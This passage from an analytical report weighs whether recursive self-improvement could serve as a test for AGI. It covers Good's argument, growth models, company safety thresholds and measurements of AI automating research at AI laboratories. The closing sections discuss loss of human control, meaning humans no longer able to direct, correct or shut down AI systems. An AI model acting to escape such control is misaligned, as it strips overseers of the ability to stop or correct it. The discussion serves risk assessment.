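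1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations leave out this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes it. Good also thought that someone would probably build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

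Good's argument starts from a machine that is better than every human at everything intellectual, a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI. He claims that superhuman ability leads to self-improvement. He doesn't claim that a machine as able as an ordinary person would improve itself, or that a machine that improves itself must be superhuman or even human-level. His argument therefore doesn't support treating self-improvement as the sign that AI has matched humans.

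In a 1959 report, Good had set a lower starting point, a machine "good enough" to design a better one. A machine well short of ultraintelligence could meet this condition, but the condition doesn't specify how capable the machine must be. Yampolskiy mentions critics who think the process needs more-than-human ability to start. If they are right, self-improvement begins only after AGI and can't be used to tell when AGI has arrived.

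A defender of the test could reply that some definitions require AGI to match the best human experts in every field, including AI research. Under such a definition, a system does have to be able to do AI research to count as AGI. But this is only one of thousands of required abilities, along with drafting contracts and diagnosing rashes, and the definition doesn't require progress to speed up once the system starts work.

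### From better machines to an explosion

Good's third step is fairly secure. If an ultraintelligent machine is about the best that humans can design, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But Good compared the machine with individuals, and thousands of people build a modern AI model. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still be worse than the whole organisation. This matters less if thousands of copies of the machine can run at once.

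The move from the third step to the fourth is much weaker, because it depends on the improvement happening repeatedly. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) restated Good's argument as a series of premises. In Prinz's (2012) summary, the crucial premise is that if there is artificial intelligence of degree n, we can expect intelligence of degree n+1, and this seems true for any n.

Even if every machine designs a better one, an intelligence explosion may not follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none reaches 120, however long the series continues. The same problem applies to Yampolskiy's compiler.

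Chalmers filled the gap with an explicit assumption, the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. He thought that denying this thesis might be the most promising way to resist the argument. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind an explosion are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence of them fails.

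AI researchers seem to share some of this doubt. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. That is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### The growth equation

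Economists have a standard way to express whether research gets easier or harder as it goes on, and several groups have applied it to AI. The most prominent recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), written by 22 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It concentrates on software because a laboratory can start using a better model almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

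Their model starts from this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of the software, t is time, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the return on extra labour, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is less than 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

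Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the labour force consists of software too. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives

(dA/dt)/A = c · A^(λ−β)

where c = k^λ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of the software. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

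Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Total time to reach 8 times the starting quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6.9 months | 28 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 45 months |

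In every row, machines do all the research and each generation builds a better one. But progress accelerates only in the first row, and in the last row it slows with every doubling. The last row would therefore pass a test of "AI that builds better AI" if the test requires only full automation, but not if it requires an accelerating loop.

### How strong the returns are

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of the ratio λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), so in two of the three subfields the data are also compatible with progress that fades. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* had similarly judged, from an earlier set of estimates, that returns might be high enough but the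 evidence was not conclusive.

Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues combine these values with a first doubling of 4.5 months, their figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. On these numbers, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

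The value of λ is questionable. In the economic model that Ord describes, λ can't be more than 1, because a second team of researchers never adds more than the first did and usually adds less. An average of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes research about 2.6 times as fast. This could happen if, for example, researchers learn from one another, but with β at about 1, the whole acceleration depends on λ being above 1.

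The pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ = 1.4 and β = 1, the ratio is 1.4 and each doubling takes 24% less time than the last. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is the same, but each doubling takes only 13% less time. Progress accelerates in both cases, but people would have much longer to notice it in the second.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons to doubt the estimates. The historical data come from years in which companies were also buying far more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from hardware, which would make the true returns lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting those would make the returns higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors of published papers, a rough proxy that could bias their results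 in either direction.

Hardware might also impose a limit, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu, whose analysis Chan and colleagues discuss, found that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but can if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale. Nobody has the data to settle which is the case. Some tasks could also be hard to automate, and a single slow human step can hold up an otherwise fast process.

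A shortage of AI workers is unlikely to limit recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of tests models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens represent a day of one researcher's work, OpenAI could generate 20 million researcher-days of work per day. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than present ones.

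### Why the curve can't go to infinity

In the first row of the doubling table, each doubling time is shorter than the last by the same proportion, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only about 50 months. In theory, the software would be infinitely good by then. Nobody who works on these models believes this will happen, but it matters what would prevent it.

Ord's answer is generation time, the time each round of the loop takes. Real improvement comes in steps, but a differential equation like the one above treats it as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research at once. A laboratory has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build the next, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord proves that if generation time has a minimum, however short, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, no matter how much each round adds.

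A minimum generation time doesn't rule out very fast improvement. Ord thinks growth could plausibly start at the pace of human research and accelerate as machines take over and generations get shorter. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster steady rate, then eventually level off as the technology approached some limit. If the test required acceleration, the system would stop passing it when growth became steady, even though it would then be improving at its fastest rate.

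### What an observer could measure

The accelerating loop is also difficult to use as an operational definition because whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially if we measure their odds of winning. Neither scale is wrong, and researchers have not agreed on a scale for general ability.

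The equation avoids this problem because A stands for something countable, usually computational efficiency. Ord points out that the equation then describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not intelligence. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would have.

Ord also concludes that, outside the simplest models, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will explode. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is compatible with several quite different futures, even though it looks like the start of an explosion. A judge could certify that progress had sped up by a stated amount on a stated measure, but not that an intelligence explosion had begun. Chan and colleagues concede that a precise operational definition of an intelligence explosion is tricky, and leave it to future work.

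### A scale that makes self-improvement a requirement

The mathematician Przemyslaw Chojecki has made the most detailed attempt to write the test down. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks systems from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 ("Full AGI"), with superintelligence above that as AAI-5. An examiner scores the system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and tool use, and combines the scores into a single index, C, using a weighted geometric mean.

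Self-improvement enters through a coefficient called κ (kappa):

κ = dC/dR

R is the total cost of the resources the system has used, such as computing time and software fees. If the system spends $1,000 on improving itself and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.52, its average κ is 0.02 per thousand dollars.

A system reaches AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", if κ stays above zero for seven days in at least one domain and the system retains most of its performance for a week, without human repairs, while the software around it changes. For AAI-3, or "Baby AGI", κ must reach a threshold fixed in advance in several domains. Full AGI must sustain that rate across domains, but self-improvement is far from sufficient on this scale. The system must also match human professionals in every family of tasks, plan and coordinate well, and deliver work at a cost that competes with expert teams.

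Chojecki separates real self-improvement from luck and from changes in the test. In his example, a system builds itself a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The score of a frozen copy also rises, from 0.78 to 0.80, perhaps because the tasks got easier. The examiner credits the system with the difference of 0.04, scaled down according to how much humans helped. Someone also has to remove the new index and confirm that the gain disappears.

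The requirement causes trouble near the top of the scale. C can't be more than 1, so a system that already scores 0.99 has at most 0.01 left to gain. If it keeps spending resources, its κ must eventually fall below any fixed threshold. A machine could therefore lose its status as full AGI because it has too little room left to improve. Chojecki recognizes that the scale compresses gains near the top and offers a stretched version, but his main definition uses the original scale.

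He also proves that, under six conditions, an AAI-3 system will reach full AGI, and then superintelligence, after using a finite amount of resources.

- The rate of self-improvement, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, keeps rising, and fast enough that it would reach its maximum after a finite outlay.
- The system never spends resources more slowly than some minimum rate.
- Every axis that is still below the required level keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.
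- The system goes on maintaining itself and adopting new tools.
- It keeps producing genuine revisions and tool integrations at a positive rate.
- Wherever it doesn't yet beat human experts by the required margin, the margin keeps growing by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources.

The theorem follows easily from these, but the conditions about axes and margins come close to assuming the conclusion. They exclude diminishing returns, which are the main reason to doubt an explosion. Similarly, a child who grows at least a centimetre a year until she is three metres tall will certainly reach three metres, but it is doubtful whether she will keep growing.

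The condition on the rate of self-improvement is even odder, because the rescaled rate reaches 1 only if κ becomes infinite, which is impossible for long in an index with a ceiling. The condition can hold for a while at most, but the theorem requires it to hold until the system is superintelligent.

### Thresholds at the companies

AI companies have written their own versions of the self-improvement test, but they use them to decide when to tighten safeguards, not when to announce AGI. They often revise the documents that contain these tests, so the wording depends on the version.

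The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if the model was a superhuman research agent, or if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept doing so for several months.

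Anthropic's 2025 policy also had two thresholds. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The other was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year.

These are much easier to apply than a test for an intelligence explosion, because they compare the pace of progress with a fixed period in the past. But they measure speed, not acceleration. A company whose research became five times as fast and then stayed at that pace would meet OpenAI's standard for speed without an accelerating loop. Measuring speed is sensible for a safety rule, since progress at five times the old pace is worrying even if it is no longer speeding up.

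A company can also cross OpenAI's "High" threshold with humans in charge of everything. The thresholds evidently reflect a view that self-improvement is a matter of degree and that its dangers begin well before full automation. Applying them doesn't require deciding whether a model is AGI.

### A narrow system that passes and a general one that fails

AlphaZero shows why the test must also require some breadth. It improved without human examples until it played board games far better than any human, but it couldn't hold a conversation or add two numbers. If self-improvement were enough, AlphaZero would have qualified as AGI in 2017. The natural response is that it didn't improve its own way of learning, which was Yampolskiy's point about weak self-improvement.

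A harder case is a system that does only AI research. It could design a successor that is better at AI research, which designs another, with the pace rising each round. This would clearly be an accelerating loop, but the system might be hopeless at running a meeting, reading an X-ray or judging whether a joke is funny.

Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. It is almost entirely digital, it offers many clear measures of success, and AI companies have more data about it than about any other occupation. An AI agent can change a program and find out within minutes whether it runs faster, whereas in biology it may have to wait for cells to grow. These features also make success at AI research weaker evidence of general ability, although the work may still take so much reading, planning and judgement that nothing narrow could do it.

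Ord reaches a related conclusion from the mathematics, that a narrow measure of ability can in principle go to infinity while important abilities are still missing. His example is METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's collection perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

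Conversely, a machine might do every kind of intellectual work as well as a good professional but never improve itself, because its owner has burned its weights into a chip that can't be rewritten and keeps it away from AI laboratories. If self-improvement is part of the definition of AGI, this machine isn't AGI. If the owner then lends it to a laboratory, where it helps design a better model, it apparently becomes AGI, although its abilities haven't changed.

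Humans are also a problem for the test, because they are the standard example of general intelligence and none of them has ever redesigned a brain. People do improve themselves constantly by learning, and collectively through science and education, and a defender of the test may count this as self-improvement. But that replaces recursive self-improvement with learning during use, a different requirement that is currently difficult for AI systems to meet.

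### Frozen weights and successor models

That difficulty is the basis of a common objection to calling present systems self-improving, or AGI. The objection is that a system can't improve itself if it can't learn continually. A model with frozen weights doesn't learn from its work. It may discover something important during a week-long research project, but the model itself is unchanged when the project ends. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues because of this weakness.

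The usual reply is that the loop can run through successor models. A frozen model can write the code, create the training data and run the experiments that produce the next model, which then does the same for its successor. Engineers similarly used lathes to cut the parts for more accurate lathes, without any lathe altering itself. Ord's definition explicitly covers a system that builds an entirely new one. Yampolskiy notes that hardly any of the original code would remain after enough rounds of improvement, so it is unclear what "self" refers to. He suggests that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

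The reply is a good argument that recursive self-improvement could happen. If AI models can do all the research that leads to better AI models, progress may accelerate even if each model's weights stay fixed after its release.

This argument works less well as a defence of the test. AGI was supposed to be a kind of machine, but on this version of the test, the thing that improves is a whole line of models, together with the data centre that trains them and the company that funds them. Whether a given model belongs to such a line depends on what its owner does with it. Two identical copies would get different verdicts if one were used in a laboratory and the other answered customers' questions about their phone bills.

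Continual learning also affects how fast the loop could run. A model that learned as it worked could pass on each discovery immediately. A series of frozen models can only do so when the next model is ready, so each generation takes at least as long as a training run. Chan and colleagues mention that improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or making training more efficient, could shorten the wait, but they consider it unclear how far either can go.

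## Measurements of AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Most of these figures count work, such as lines of code or the hours that AI agents spend running. A few estimate how much AI speeds up the research, and only those bear directly on whether a self-improving loop has begun. The counts of work are consistent with very different views of AI's growing role in research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says that some observers see this role as a sign of full automation to come, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

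### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the best-known figure. It reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. Anthropic counted lines that its records could attribute to Claude. It considers the count conservative because the records have gaps, and because other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

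Outsiders have doubted such claims before. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later several articles reported him as saying that this was now true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it wasn't. The 80% figure is easier to interpret because Anthropic explained what it had counted, but the company still did the counting itself.

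Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed. AI's share of the code can therefore rise without AI taking over work that people used to do.

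### Who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures tasks instead of lines of code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5 it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human help.

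Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic calculated these numbers from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. It hopes other laboratories will publish comparable figures.

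Full automation would require AL5, where the share is still zero. A company could reach 100% at AL4 with people still supervising every task, so a rise to 26% is not a quarter of the way to full automation.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal from the previous autumn of having an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement relies on OpenAI's own measurements.

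By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours solving the problem.

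Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success generally became more common between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's definition of an intern involves longer tasks, lasting a few days. The tally also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes. The writer Ramez Naam, however, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in his article *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026).

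Agents also do little of the planning. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of their output, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

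If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20% would limit the speed-up to five times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The fraction p has to be a share of the time the work used to take, which lines of code don't measure. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it instantly, p is only 0.16 and the research as a whole goes about 1.2 times as fast.

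Anthropic has already run into this limit. Human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code, and employees now have far more ideas and new tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It adds that limited computing power may hold research back more as other obstacles disappear.

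In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kwa, a researcher at METR, discusses how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code could have sped up its research. If engineers need code and other work in fixed proportion, the time the other work takes limits how much more code they can use, even if coding is instant. For example, an engineer who spends half her time on each could do twice as much other work if coding were instant, so she would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests that engineers now write more code for each decision they make, and the extra code is presumably worth less. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

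Employees' own estimates are much higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October employees using the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

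Individuals can gain a lot from AI while their company gains much less. If AI made 55% of the research 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

### Research projects run by agents

Other evidence comes from giving agents a research task and measuring how well they do it. Anthropic repeats one such test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training runs, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code was.

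In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked more independently on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, where the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

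Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without that kind of score in an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

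The agents did very well in Anthropic's experiment, where they had a score to raise, but badly in these two projects, where they had to convince an expert that they had found something. Two projects are a small sample, though, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement too. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher's next step was unhelpful. It gave its models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was strong, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

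### How much faster Anthropic's research is going

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has helped double the pace of research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but not necessarily all of it, and that the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

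Anthropic's position on this threshold changed over the autumn of 2026. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic still found no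 sustained twofold speed-up caused by AI.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models.

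METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these findings at length, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of results from other ways of analysing the benchmarks.

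| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | As thezvi reports it |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, main index result | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Includes the newest unreleased models |
| METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 | Adds models from other laboratories |
| METR, range of methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Varies how the benchmarks are analysed |

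The low end of that range would mean almost no acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reasons for caution from METR. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR adds that the estimate could instead be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

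AI progress can speed up for reasons other than the use of AI in research. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. On a simple reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's central figures therefore fall slightly short of a doubling by AI alone, which Anthropic's threshold doesn't require. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration started.

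Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the part of the finding that matters most to the self-improvement test.

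On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the future pace of research.

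There is good reason to let expectations count in a safety rule, because by the time benchmark scores show that research has accelerated, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admits that it has missed such an acceleration in the past. But a forecast that AI will double the pace of research is much weaker evidence for the self-improvement test than a measured doubling. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

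### From a faster laboratory to a loop

Even if METR's central estimate is right and Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, that is not by itself an accelerating loop. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a graph of Anthropic's test scores that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. A one-off jump in speed could cause a single bend like this, whereas a loop would make the graph keep getting steeper. A year of results from a handful of models is too little to tell which is happening.

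METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

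The people running the laboratories are less hesitant. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and asked the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the day his company released its figures. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki warned of growing dangers from accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The programmer Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement seems to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

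Amodei and Pachocki should be taken seriously partly because they can see data that outsiders can't. But their companies benefit when investors believe that progress is about to speed up, although neither man had an obvious commercial motive to ask for a slowdown. Amodei's claim goes beyond the published measurements under the definition that requires full automation or an accelerating loop. It is easier to defend if "starting to happen" means that AI now contributes a lot to making its successors.

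Forecasts of what comes next are strikingly close to the present:

- OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It would work under human supervision, so success would not amount to full automation.
- Chan and colleagues, the 22 researchers whose growth model appeared in the previous section, mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do research projects lasting months by mid-2028.
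- Benjamin Todd extends the trend in Anthropic's index to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year.

Todd's extrapolation depends on the remaining work being about as easy to automate as the first quarter was. Amdahl's law and the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that it may be harder, because people's remaining tasks include choosing problems and deciding which results to believe. Anthropic replies that models may eventually acquire judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Sceptics' recent forecasts have also done poorly. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

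### A measurement that would settle it

A company could test full automation directly by giving its best model the code, data and computing budget that went into building that model, and letting it try to produce a successor without any human contribution. Outside examiners would then compare this successor with one that human researchers had built on the same budget, testing both on tasks that neither had seen. If the model's successor was clearly better than the model itself, the model would have passed the test of AI that builds better AI. A stricter standard would require the successor to be as good as the human-built one.

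An accelerating loop would take longer to demonstrate, because each new model would have to build the next for several generations, with each equal gain in capability arriving sooner than the last on the same amount of hardware. In an ordinary laboratory, where people and AI work together, researchers could isolate the effect of AI by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without the newest model. This would measure the speed-up without relying on anyone's guess, but it would deliberately slow some projects down.

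Only a few companies have the models and computing power for such trials, and each has a stake in the results. Evaluators such as METR could certify the results if they had full access and the right to publish their evidence. Anthropic has promised to host outside evaluators, and OpenAI says that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Neither step would guarantee a proper trial. Leaving the agents unsupervised during a trial of full automation would be dangerous, but people could watch every step and stop the run at any time, as long as they didn't help.

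## Loss of human control over decisions as the test

During a trial of that kind, people would keep the power to stop the run. Under the control test, the model would therefore not be AGI, however good its successor turned out to be, because AGI arrives only when humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the machines that make the decisions. Hardly anyone has written this down as a definition of AGI, but several official texts define loss of control itself, because regulators and scientists treat it as a risk.

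### Official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely expensive or impossible. This definition excludes computer viruses, because they are not general-purpose AI systems. It also excludes a stolen model that follows the thieves' orders, because somebody still controls it. A system that deletes the wrong files and then obeys an order to stop doesn't count either, because regaining control was easy.

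The European Union sets a lower bar in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to CSET, providers must always assess this risk and three others: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

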